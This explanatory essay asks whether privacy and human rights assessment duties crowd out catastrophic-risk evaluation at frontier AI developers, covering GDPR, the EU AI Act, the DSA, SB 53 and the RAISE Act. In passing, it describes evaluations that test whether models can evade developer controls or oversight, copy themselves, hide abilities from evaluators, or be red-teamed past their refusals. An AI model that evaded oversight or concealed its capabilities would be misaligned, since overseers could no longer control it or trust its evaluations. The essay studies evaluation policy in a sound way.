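# Do privacy and human rights assessments crowd out catastrophic-risk evaluation in AI firms?

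## The assessments AI firms must carry out

Several bodies of law require companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) to assess their products for risk. Data protection law covers how companies handle personal information, equality law covers discrimination, and product law covers injuries to users. A newer and smaller group of laws covers catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that a model contributes to mass harm, for example by helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping human control. These laws apply to frontier developers, the few firms (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) that train the most capable general-purpose models.

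Frontier developers also owe many of the older privacy and human rights duties, which raises the worry that this work uses up staff, time and attention that a firm would otherwise spend looking for catastrophic dangers. Some worry about the reverse, that work on catastrophic risk takes resources from privacy and human rights work. To test either worry, it helps to know what each duty requires, whom it binds and when it begins, because some duties cited in this debate rarely apply to AI developers and others have not yet taken effect.

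### One release, five assessments

A hypothetical Californian developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue is about to release a chatbot in Europe and the United States. The chatbot runs on a new general-purpose model that can write, program, search the web and make images. The chatbot remembers earlier conversations, and the developer plans to train later models on them. A bank in Lyon wants to use the same model in a tool that scores loan applicants.

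The memory feature and the plan to reuse conversations require a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires one before any processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The developer must carry it out because it is the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Its staff describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out safeguards. If a chatbot user typed in a friend's medical history, for example, staff would need to know how long the system would keep it, who could read it, and whether a later model might repeat it to a stranger. If a high risk remains after the safeguards, the developer must consult the data protection authority before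 going ahead. The GDPR does not require publication, so outsiders seldom see a DPIA.

The bank must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) for its tool under Article 27 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Article 27 applies to deployers, which use an AI system or model in their work, rather than to providers, which develop one and place it on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the bank must describe where in its lending process it will use the tool, for how long and how often, which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what harm they could suffer. The bank must also describe how its staff will oversee the tool and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must then notify a national authority of the results. The assessment covers more than privacy, because an applicant whom the tool marks down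 for her postcode may have been treated unfairly even if the bank handled her data properly.

A fairness test is narrower and more numerical. Testers might feed a lending tool pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's name, or compare outcomes across groups. New York City requires employers and employment agencies to have their automated hiring tools audited for bias. The audits use an "impact ratio", which is the selection rate of one group divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

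EU law has no equivalent test for a general chatbot. Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lets providers of other systems and models process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where bias testing strictly requires it, but does not oblige them to test. A developer that checks its chatbot for bias therefore does so largely by choice, or to protect itself against discrimination claims.

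In a product-safety review, staff look for ways the chatbot could hurt its user, such as by recommending a wrong dose of medicine, encouraging self-harm or showing sexual content to a child. No single law prescribes the whole review. California requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The EU's revised product liability directive treats software as a product, so developers have good reason to keep records of what they tested. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

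One part of the safety review became more pressing on 2 December 2026, when the AI Act began to ban systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. For a system with another purpose, the European Union's amending regulation applies the ban to the provider only if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The developer in the example could hardly know whether the ban applies to it without testing whether its image generator can be made to produce such material.

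A catastrophic-risk evaluation concerns harm to people who may never have used the chatbot. Testers check whether the model could give a novice real help developing a biological weapon, break into a defended computer network, or evade its developer's controls. They often weaken or remove the model's refusals first to see the worst it can do, and they test separately whether people can get around its safeguards. The developer compares the results with its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. It then reports its tests and safeguards in a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release.

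### Who owes which assessment

The table lists the main legal duties behind these assessments and their status in December 2026. Numbers such as 10²⁵ refer to the computing operations used to train a model, which legislators use as a rough proxy for its capability.

| Duty | Who owes it | What triggers it | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35 | Controllers of personal data | Processing likely to create a high risk to people | DPIA, usually internal | Applies since May 2018 |
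| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies; private providers of public services; deployers in credit scoring and in life and health insurance | First use of a high-risk system | FRIA, with results sent to an authority | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Records of evaluations; under the Code of Practice, a safety framework and a model report | Applies since 2 August 2025 |
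| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Very large online platforms and search engines | Designation, at 45 million monthly EU users; then yearly and before critical new features | Risk assessment report, published later | ChatGPT must comply by January 2027 |
| California privacy regulations | Businesses above the size limits in the state's privacy act | Processing that presents a significant privacy risk | Risk assessment, with a summary filed with the state | In force since January 2026; existing processing by the end of 2027 |
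| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Training above 10²⁶ operations; release of a new model | Safety framework and transparency report, both public | Applies since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much as in SB 53 | Public safety framework; incident reports | Applies from 1 January 2027 |

Article 55 of the AI Act is the EU's main duty on catastrophic risk, though the Act's term is "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The legal definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, but Taylor Wessing explain that its provider can argue that it does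 not. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, and the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* explicitly includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. According to the European Commission, most of the providers concerned have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document they can use to show that they comply.

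California took a different approach with SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which prescribes no particular tests. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new model. The law defines catastrophic risk much more narrowly than the EU does, as the risk of a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also arise in one of a few ways, such as the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Discrimination by a hiring model falls outside this definition, even if it affects a million applicants. New York has amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act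 to follow SB 53 closely, but requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most Californian cases.

California's privacy regulations resemble the GDPR but have narrower triggers. A business must weigh the benefits of its processing against the risks to consumers if, for example, it sells personal information, handles sensitive information such as health data, or uses automated tools for significant decisions about people. If the activity began after the start of 2026, the business must do the assessment before starting it. An early draft would have covered the use of personal information to train large language models, the type of model behind chatbots. The final regulations dropped that and kept the requirement only for training for a few purposes, such as significant decisions and facial recognition. So the imagined developer's plan to train on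 conversations would not by itself require an assessment in California, though the health details in those conversations probably would.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, also uses the phrase "systemic risk", but for risks that arise from a service's very large audience, regardless of the model's capabilities. On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to face these rules, according to Schumacher (2026), in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT has 159 million, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. OpenAI must now assess risks related to illegal content, harm to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security, according to the European Commission's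 *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. Much of what the imagined developer might do as a voluntary product-safety review would become compulsory once its chatbot reached that size and the Commission designated it.

### Why Article 27 rarely binds a model developer

The FRIA applies to far fewer AI companies than discussions of AI regulation often suggest. Public bodies and private firms that provide public services must carry one out for all the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act except critical infrastructure. Other private firms must do so only if they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces the recitals, the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles. The duty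 falls on deployers (the organisations that use an AI system), according to the recitals, because they know the context of use and the people it will affect, and can spot risks that nobody foresaw during development. The recitals also list education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as fields in which a private firm may be providing a public service.

Developing a model does not by itself make a company any of these. If the Californian developer used its own model to screen its job applicants, it would be deploying a high-risk system, because recruitment is a high-risk use, and would have other duties under the Act. It still would not have to carry out a FRIA, because hiring its own staff is not a public service. It would have to carry one out if it ran, say, a public tutoring service that used AI to grade pupils.

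Some of the work can still fall to the developer. Article 27 allows a deployer to rely on an impact assessment the provider has already done, and the bank must take account of the information its provider supplies. Large customers may well ask for both. If the bank turns a general chatbot into a loan-scoring system, the bank becomes the provider of that system, and the original developer must give it technical documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. The developer can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, an exception the European Union kept in the 2026 amendments. All this takes up a developer's time, but preparing documentation for customers takes much less than assessing every use of the model separately.

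### The European timetable

The duties in the AI Act start at different times. Providers of models with systemic risk have had to comply with Article 55 since 2 August 2025, although they have until August 2027 for models already on the market by then. The Commission held technical discussions with providers during the first year but could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August 2026.

Most duties on high-risk systems were originally due to begin on that same day. The amending regulation, known as the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them when it took effect on 27 July, less than a week before. According to its recitals, the delay was due to late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up their authorities. High-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, now have until 2 December 2027. AI in regulated products, such as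 medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

The delay clearly covers the FRIA, though accounts have disagreed about this. The new Article 113 postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, except Article 6(5), which deals with guidelines on classification. The FRIA requirement is in Article 27, which is part of Section 3. It covers only systems that count as high-risk because they appear in Annex III, so it now applies from 2 December 2027.

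Even then, many systems will be exempt for a while. As Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out, the Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A system's date is set by the first unit of its type and model to reach the market. If the Lyon bank puts its loan-scoring tool into service in November 2027 and does not significantly change the design, it can keep using the tool without a FRIA. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

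No organisation has yet had to complete a FRIA under the Act, while frontier developers have had to carry out catastrophic-risk evaluations for sixteen months. FRIAs could have displaced those evaluations only if firms were preparing early for a duty that falls mostly on their customers. The GDPR is a much more plausible cause of displacement, because it has applied since 2018, it binds developers directly, and a chatbot with a memory handles a lot of personal data.

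### Human rights duties that do reach developers

Article 55 itself requires some human rights work. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The weight that the Code of Practice gives to these threats to rights is disputed. For developers in Europe, some rights assessment therefore falls under the same legal duty as catastrophic-risk evaluation, whereas SB 53 does not cover privacy or discrimination.

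A developer can also become the provider of a high-risk system. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the example of software that sorts CVs for recruiters. If the Californian developer sells such a product under its own name after 2 December 2027, it must manage the product's risks to fundamental rights throughout its life and examine the data behind it for bias. These duties come from selling a recruitment tool, so they would apply equally to a small software company that has never trained a frontier model.

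Corporate due diligence law covers more of a company's activities but applies to fewer companies. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 requires large firms to identify, prevent and remedy harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations, their subsidiaries and parts of their supply chains. It originally covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover. Amendments adopted in February 2026 raised those thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. A company from outside the EU is covered only if its turnover within the EU exceeds €1.5 billion. Alphabet and Microsoft are well above that threshold, while the developer in the example is well below it if its revenue is near $500 million. Under the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, every company, including smaller firms, should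 carry out similar checks, but the principles are not legally binding.

For the companies it does cover, the directive fits AI awkwardly. It covers their contractors, including those whose workers label training data, often for low pay. Downstream, it covers only partners that distribute, transport or store a product on the company's behalf, so what the Lyon bank does with a model falls largely outside the developer's duty. Companies need not comply until July 2029.

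## What crowding out means and how the argument runs

A duty to assess privacy or discrimination crowds out catastrophic-risk evaluation if it leads a developer to do less of that evaluation than it would have done without the duty. Suppose a developer spends 5,000 staff hours on catastrophic-risk evaluation one year and 8,000 the next, when a new privacy duty takes effect. The duty still crowded out some evaluation if the developer would have spent 9,000 hours without it. If the hours instead fell to 4,000, but only because a rival's launch made the developer bring its own release forward, the duty crowded out nothing. Figures on how a developer's work changed are therefore not enough to show whether a duty crowded out evaluation, because nobody can observe what the developer would have done without it.

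By the same definition, a duty to evaluate catastrophic risk crowds out privacy work if the developer does less privacy work than it would have without the duty.

### Problems that resemble crowding out

A developer may test too little for catastrophic risk for reasons unrelated to its other assessments. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes competing AI firms as largely taking a "we'll deal with it when we get there" approach to catastrophic risk, and treats this as a market failure. A firm that delays a release to test it bears the cost of the delay, while much of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers. The paper proposes compulsory insurance, with insurers requiring minimum safeguards. If market failure fully explains the lack of testing, repealing every privacy duty would not change how much firms evaluate catastrophic risk.

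Symbolic compliance is a different problem from crowding out. It occurs when a firm's policies, forms and offices show obedience to a law without achieving the law's purpose. A data protection impact assessment copied from last year's protects nobody, but it takes very little of other people's time. It adds to crowding out only if the finished form leads people to stop looking for other dangers.

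Two duties can also conflict directly, when one forbids what the other needs. For example, a rule that made developers delete every conversation after a week could stop them from tracing a user who had sought help with a weapon over several months, and hiring more staff would not solve that. Firms do complain of such conflicts. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) cites Google's 2021 comments on the draft AI Act, which urged the EU to prioritize privacy-enhancing technologies, such as methods that train a model on users' own devices. Google said these would make it difficult to show that training data met the Act's requirements, or to give regulators direct access to the data. This conflict was between privacy and data oversight and did not involve catastrophic risk.

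### Lost resources and false reassurance

One assessment could crowd out another by using up assessment capacity, which is the staff, time, computing power and senior attention that a firm has for finding and judging risks. For example, an engineer might spend March documenting how long a chatbot stores conversations instead of testing whether the model can evade its monitoring.

Crowding out could also happen without taking any staff time away from catastrophic-risk evaluation. An executive who learns that staff have completed the privacy, fairness and product-safety reviews with no serious findings may be falsely reassured that the company has been careful, and ask fewer questions about cyberattacks.

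Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern in *Bench-2-CoP*. They used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. Only 844 questions (0.4%) related to loss of control, and none tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own. Prandi and colleagues write that the dominance of tests for bias, unreliability and hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) "crowds out" the evaluation of other risks and creates "a false sense of security", since a firm could report extensive safety testing and leave whole categories of risk unexamined.

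Prandi and colleagues' evidence is weaker than their wording suggests. The number of questions is a poor measure of effort. One bias benchmark accounts for 58,492 of the questions, and a computer can run them largely unattended, whereas a serious test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon needs experts and careful design. The six benchmarks also leave out the confidential evaluations that firms commission from specialist organisations, as they acknowledge. They did not study legal duties or observe any manager being reassured by a bias score. They found that popular public benchmarks cover catastrophic risks very poorly, which would be true even if nobody had to test for bias.

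### The four premises

Set out in full, the argument that privacy and human rights assessments crowd out catastrophic-risk evaluation has four premises:

1. The assessments draw on the same scarce capacity as catastrophic-risk evaluation.
2. Firms serve privacy and rights duties first, because authorities and courts enforce them better.
3. Compliance routines replace judgement about severe risks.
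4. Without the privacy and rights duties, the freed capacity would go to catastrophic-risk evaluation.

The claim about lost resources depends on premises 1, 2 and 4. If a firm's privacy lawyers and its weapons testers share nothing, not even a manager, extra work for the lawyers takes nothing from the testers. If they do share something, the firm still has to choose what to cut or delay, and it could protect the weapons tests by postponing a new feature. If a legislature repealed the duty, the firm could use the spare capacity to release products faster. The claim does not depend on premise 3, because privacy staff who think hard about every case will probably use more of the firm's capacity than staff who tick boxes.

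The claim about false reassurance depends on premise 3 but not on the first two, since a firm with unlimited staff could still mistake completed forms for safety. It also depends on a modified version of premise 4, that without the paperwork managers would have looked harder at severe risks, though they might instead have looked at no risks at all.

The opposite claim, that catastrophic-risk work displaces rights work, reverses some of the premises. Firms would have to put catastrophic risk first, perhaps because falling short of a public safety framework is more embarrassing than writing a thin rights assessment that outsiders never see. They would also have to be willing to use any freed capacity for work on privacy and discrimination.

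Interviews with developers give some evidence of how firms choose among risks. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) reports on 35 people who build AI agents, which are systems that use a model to carry out tasks with software tools. Eleven ranked risks partly by the financial or legal consequences of breaking rules such as those in the GDPR. Fourteen considered whether a risk would spoil the agent's work, and 13 considered whether it would put off users. Nine said time pressure had led them to postpone dealing with risks, and ten said this work competed with business priorities. So the law and time pressure both influenced how some developers handled risks, but the competition they described was between managing risks and building the product. Their examples included bank transactions and customer support, and nobody described a privacy review displacing a test for weapons or loss of control.

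Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, come closer to stating premise 2. They suggest that firms will probably prioritize risks that regulation covers, such as discrimination, because breaking the law can lead to fines or exclusion from a market. This is one of five explanations they give for the industry's choice of risks, and they say the list rests heavily on their own perception. The risks they consider neglected are addiction and deskilling (the loss of skills through reliance on AI). In the company documents they searched, attention to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological and nuclear threats grew over the last two years of the study period, which ended in 2025. That growth doesn't suggest neglect, though attention might have grown faster under different laws.

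Premise 4 deserves more attention than it has had. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several possible drawbacks of regulation, including that it may get in the way of firms' own, more sensible rules. The post rejects this idea because AI companies' track records give little reason to expect them to do the right thing unprompted.

### How much time a new duty could take

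The amount of time a duty takes from catastrophic-risk evaluation depends on how the firm absorbs the new work. A simple formula separates the steps:

Time lost to catastrophic-risk evaluation = new workload × share not met by hiring or automation × share of the rest taken from that evaluation

Suppose a new privacy duty requires 1,000 hours of specialist work before a major release. The firm covers 70% of this by hiring people and automating forms, which leaves 30% for its existing staff. Those employees would otherwise have spent most of that time on product work and ordinary security, and a tenth of it on catastrophic-risk evaluation. Catastrophic-risk evaluation therefore loses 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 30 hours, or 3% of the hours the duty requires.

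The duty also takes two hours from the committee of senior executives that decides whether to release the model. The firm cannot hire a second chief executive to add to the committee's time, so both hours come out of its other work. Half of the committee's time normally goes to catastrophic risk, and the privacy item reduces the time for everything else on the agenda in proportion. Catastrophic-risk work therefore loses 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1 hour, or 50% of the time the duty requires.

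One hour is far less than 30, but it comes out of a much smaller total. If the firm's testers have 6,000 hours for catastrophic-risk evaluation before the release, losing 30 cuts that time by 0.5%. If the committee would have spent four of its eight hours on catastrophic risk, losing one of those four cuts that time by a quarter. Senior attention may therefore matter more than headcount, because doubling the number of testers would not give executives more time to read the findings.

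The answer depends heavily on the two shares. If the firm could not hire anyone in time, and half of the lost hours came from catastrophic-risk evaluation, the 1,000-hour duty would take 500 hours from that evaluation. If outside lawyers did all the work, it would take none. The formula also ignores work that serves both purposes, such as finding out who at the company can read users' conversations, and it cannot account for false reassurance.

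OpenAI conceded in its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, which opposed duplicate state rules in California, that large firms can absorb compliance costs while "early-stage teams often cannot". Money solves only part of the problem, though, because hiring becomes harder if every firm is looking for the same people. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses extending safety duties to companies that modify other developers' models, and warns of a shortage of people qualified to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. In that example, however, the added demand for experts comes from more safety work, and privacy duties play no part.

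### Who makes the claim

The most direct statement of the crowding-out claim is an invented dialogue in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a July 2023 post on the online forum LessWrong. A safety researcher called Alice is worried about what her company's new model can do, but her manager tells her to drop the subject and get the model past a federal regulator. The regulator is blocking the release under its "equity clauses" because the model is slightly worse than the last one at recognising some faces, particularly those with tattoos or heavy piercings. Alice thinks the defect will do little harm. Her manager agrees, but asks her not to put that in an email. The model has already passed the regulator's standard safety checks, which predate an important technical advance.

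The story contains all four premises, but also a good reason to doubt the last. Alice has already spent two months looking for dangers, a colleague has spent another, and they have found nothing. The manager's boss has been losing patience for weeks. Without the regulator, the company might well have released the model at once instead of giving Alice more time. The imaginary regulator can also veto a release over a fairness defect, which gives managers an overwhelming reason to fix that first. The GDPR gives authorities no such routine veto, since developers carry out their own impact assessments.

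The post presents its stories as patterns rather than predictions, but it says misdirected effort will be far more common than the dialogue suggests. It cites institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects, as a precedent, but offers no evidence from AI companies.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has described a similar mechanism at his own company, but there the cause was a policy on catastrophic risk. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Karnofsky led development of the new version of Anthropic's safety framework, released on 24 February 2026. In a personal post on the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky argues that overly demanding commitments can divert safety-minded staff from their top priorities to compliance, and can encourage people to meet the letter of a requirement while ignoring its spirit. The old framework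 led Anthropic to concentrate on a few security measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave its network, which make a model harder to steal. Karnofsky worries that less glamorous security work suffered as a result.

Karnofsky also credits the old framework with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than they would otherwise have been, because it obliged many busy teams to cooperate. He was defending a decision to loosen the framework, so he had reason to stress its drawbacks. Even so, he watched its requirements redirect Anthropic's safety staff, and his account makes premise 1 more believable for work within catastrophic risk. It is not evidence about whether privacy lawyers and rights specialists compete with those staff.

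Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, is a prominent critic of rights assessments for AI, but he does not claim that they crowd out catastrophic-risk evaluation. In a December 2024 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, he objects to state laws that would require both developers and users of AI to assess in advance how it might disadvantage protected groups. His main example is a Colorado law, the only one that had passed at the time.

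Ball accepts that such an assessment can make sense for a bank that trains a simple model to predict whether applicants will repay their loans. The model does one job, the bank's past lending may well reflect discrimination, and adopting the model is a large project anyway. He then imagines a dentist who asks a general-purpose model to help with invoices. Within a minute, the model has automated most of the office's paperwork and designed a new pricing system. Since new prices could affect some groups of patients more than others, the dentist must write an impact assessment describing the model's purpose and intended uses. But the dentist doesn't yet know what the model can do, and can't find out by using it at work until the assessment is finished.

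Ball predicts that businesses faced with this would centralise their decisions about AI, discourage employees from experimenting, and stick to outdated plans rather than do more paperwork. Adoption would slow, and America's frontier AI sector could weaken. Ball would exempt general-purpose generative models from these laws and limit the definition of discrimination to intentional cases. One reader commented on the essay that a dentist who overhauls a practice with a system nobody there understands is being irresponsible, and that some check seems necessary even if an impact assessment is the wrong one.

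Whoever is right about the dentist, the hours in this example come from a dental practice, not from the developer's catastrophic-risk team. Ball's earlier essay, *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2024), also objects to bureaucracy, comparing these assessments to the environmental reviews that have made it harder to build things in America. For frontier AI, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes instead that laws cover large developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses. Ball has also warned that early regulation could lock society into dealing with the wrong problem. Robert Wiblin's summary of their interview gives the example of focusing on rogue AI when the real danger is concentrated power. In that case, a rule about catastrophic risk would cause the misplaced attention.

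*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) makes another related claim, using a formal model to show that weak safety rules can backfire, depending on whether they target the developer of a general-purpose model or the specialists who adapt it. The rules backfire by disturbing the arrangement between those companies, which would happen even if each had plenty of staff.

Yew and Judge, by contrast, argue that firms use technologies and practices associated with "AI safety" to resist regulation, including data protection law. In 2018, for example, Google and Mastercard combined encrypted data to work out whether people who had seen an advertisement online later bought the product in a shop. Google said that the encryption prevented either side from seeing the other's personally identifiable information. Yew and Judge explain that a firm can use this kind of argument to claim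 that privacy law does not apply to the data. They also see catastrophic-risk evaluations as a way for firms to influence future laws. When California was considering SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, Anthropic's chief executive argued that evaluation was a young science and that this was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

Yew and Judge's account complicates two of the crowding-out argument's premises, although they do not say that these technologies fail to protect people or that one kind of assessment takes hours from another. A firm that designs its products to escape privacy law is unlikely to put privacy duties first when it assigns staff. And if evaluations help a firm persuade legislators to rely on voluntary standards, it has a commercial reason to carry out at least some of them, however much privacy work it has. The crowding-out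 argument could itself be useful to a company that wants weaker privacy laws, which is a good reason to ask for evidence but does not make the argument false.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, has objected to the reverse order of priorities. CDT (2024) called the first draft of the EU's Code of Practice "backwards" for ranking speculative risks above "actual risks being posed here and now", and pointed out that small companies and open-source projects have limited resources. The third draft went further in the direction CDT disliked. According to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, it moved discrimination to an optional list and required developers to assess only four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025)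 complained that privacy risks had also become optional.

The final Code kept the same four risks. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code* reports that the drafters moved fundamental rights because developers cannot know all the ways others will use a general-purpose model, so responsibility should fall on the companies that build products with it. That reason is about who should be responsible and does not involve a shortage of staff. CDT's complaint is likewise about what the Code requires. To show crowding out, CDT would need evidence that compulsory work on the four risks led developers to do less on privacy and discrimination than they otherwise would have.

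## Do the assessments draw on the same staff, time and computing power?

Privacy and rights assessments can take a resource away from catastrophic-risk evaluation only if both use it and the firm cannot get more of it in time. A virologist is hard to replace, but a firm would not ask one to write a data protection impact assessment. A junior lawyer could help with either kind of work, but the firm can hire another or pay an outside practice. Premise 1 may therefore be true of only some resources.

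### Specialist staff

According to the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice, a suitable evaluator of a catastrophic risk might have a PhD relevant to it, have designed a widely used test for it, or have worked in the field for three years. That suggests a microbiologist for biological weapons and a penetration tester for cyberattacks. A DPIA needs someone who knows data protection law and can trace where a product sends personal data. If a firm stopped doing DPIAs, the staff it freed could not take over the biology tests.

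OpenAI has given different teams different jobs. In February 2025, the company described a preparedness team that identifies and measures potential catastrophic risks, research teams that work on making models safe and reliable, and platform safety teams that write the usage policies, look for misuse and act against offenders (OpenAI, 2025). The platform safety teams share what they learn with the others. The teams may still compete for money, but extra work for platform safety need not take staff away from catastrophic-risk tests.

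Engineers can move between the two kinds of work more easily. Someone who can test whether a model repeats private details from its training data could probably learn to test whether it hides its abilities from evaluators. Red teamers, who attack a model to see what it will do, also have transferable skills, since a trick that gets a chatbot to encourage self-harm may also get it to explain how to make a nerve agent. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the company's Content Adversarial Red Team completed over 350 exercises in 2025, including some on child safety. If demand for such exercises suddenly doubled, Google might borrow testers from work on weapons or cyberattacks. The competition for testers would then come from product safety work and have little to do with DPIAs.

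Firms can get some extra capacity from outside. Before releasing Gemini 3, Google obtained assessments from specialist companies such as Apollo Research and Dreadnode, and gave the UK AI Security Institute early access. The Code requires independent evaluations for most new models with systemic risk, but it excuses a provider that searches early and finds nobody qualified, so the drafters evidently expected a shortage. The experts who led the drafting also wrote that the UK institute had recruited staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. On this evidence, developers are more likely to lose evaluators to a government than to their own privacy departments.

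### Lawyers and policy staff

Premise 1 is more plausible for lawyers, because laws such as California's SB 53 have turned part of catastrophic-risk work into legal work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, puts the legal department in charge of updates. The general counsel and chief compliance officer can propose changes, as can the heads of preparedness and safety systems. OpenAI must reassess the framework at least once every 12 months. Google DeepMind has promised to review its framework yearly, as has Meta in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. If the same lawyers also handle data protection, a new privacy law could easily delay these reviews.

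Delays in legal work would mostly affect documents. A lawyer who spends April on a data protection impact assessment may update the safety framework in June instead of May, while the biologists carry on testing. The delay would do more harm if testers needed legal advice before starting, for example on whether they may order a particular genetic sequence. Firms can usually hire outside lawyers, and they can automate simpler reviews, as Meta has done for many product changes.

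Anthropic has tried to stop legal requirements from reshaping its catastrophic-risk policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only the catastrophic risks that the company considers most important, and separate documents deal with any further legal requirements. The company covers other concerns through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Separate documents may keep the scaling policy short and focused, but the same people could still be writing all of them.

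Surveys of ordinary companies show much more sharing of staff. *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (Jones, Kanthasamy and colleagues, 2024), a survey by the privacy association IAPP, found that over 80% of privacy professionals had taken on further responsibilities. Among chief privacy officers, 69% had become responsible for AI governance and 37% for compliance with cybersecurity rules. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) analysed answers from more than 670 people in 45 countries. Half of AI governance professionals worked in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams, and 31% of respondents said competing priorities reduced the attention their organisation gave to AI governance. Companies that built their AI programmes on their privacy programmes often just added AI questions to their existing privacy forms.

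A more recent survey suggests that these teams are also getting smaller. ISACA, an association for specialists in IT audit and security, put the median privacy team at five people in its 2026 report, down from eight a year earlier. Of those surveyed, 47% said their technical privacy teams were understaffed, and half expected budget cuts within a year. These expectations may be too pessimistic, because fewer budgets had shrunk than respondents predicted the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Data Privacy Teams Face Staffing Shortages and Budget Constraints, ISACA Warns*. Jones and colleagues also reported growing privacy teams and budgets in 2024. The two associations survey different people, so it is hard to know how much of the fall in team size is real.

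Neither survey describes frontier developers. Most respondents work for organisations that use AI, such as banks and retailers, and that have no catastrophic-risk evaluators who could be diverted to privacy work. At these organisations, "AI governance" might mean checking a tool that sorts CVs or deciding what employees may paste into a chatbot. A firm with a five-person privacy team almost has to give several duties to one person, whereas a frontier developer can afford a specialist for each.

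If the surveys show anything being crowded out, it is privacy work. Privacy professionals have taken on AI governance on top of their existing jobs, often without extra staff, so their data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) may well have become less thorough. Neither survey measured whether they had, and the new duties seldom concerned catastrophic risk.

### Computing power

Computing power is easier to reassign than staff. The same chips can run a bias test and then a cyberattack test. But a data protection impact assessment needs almost no computing power, because it consists of interviews, analysis and writing.

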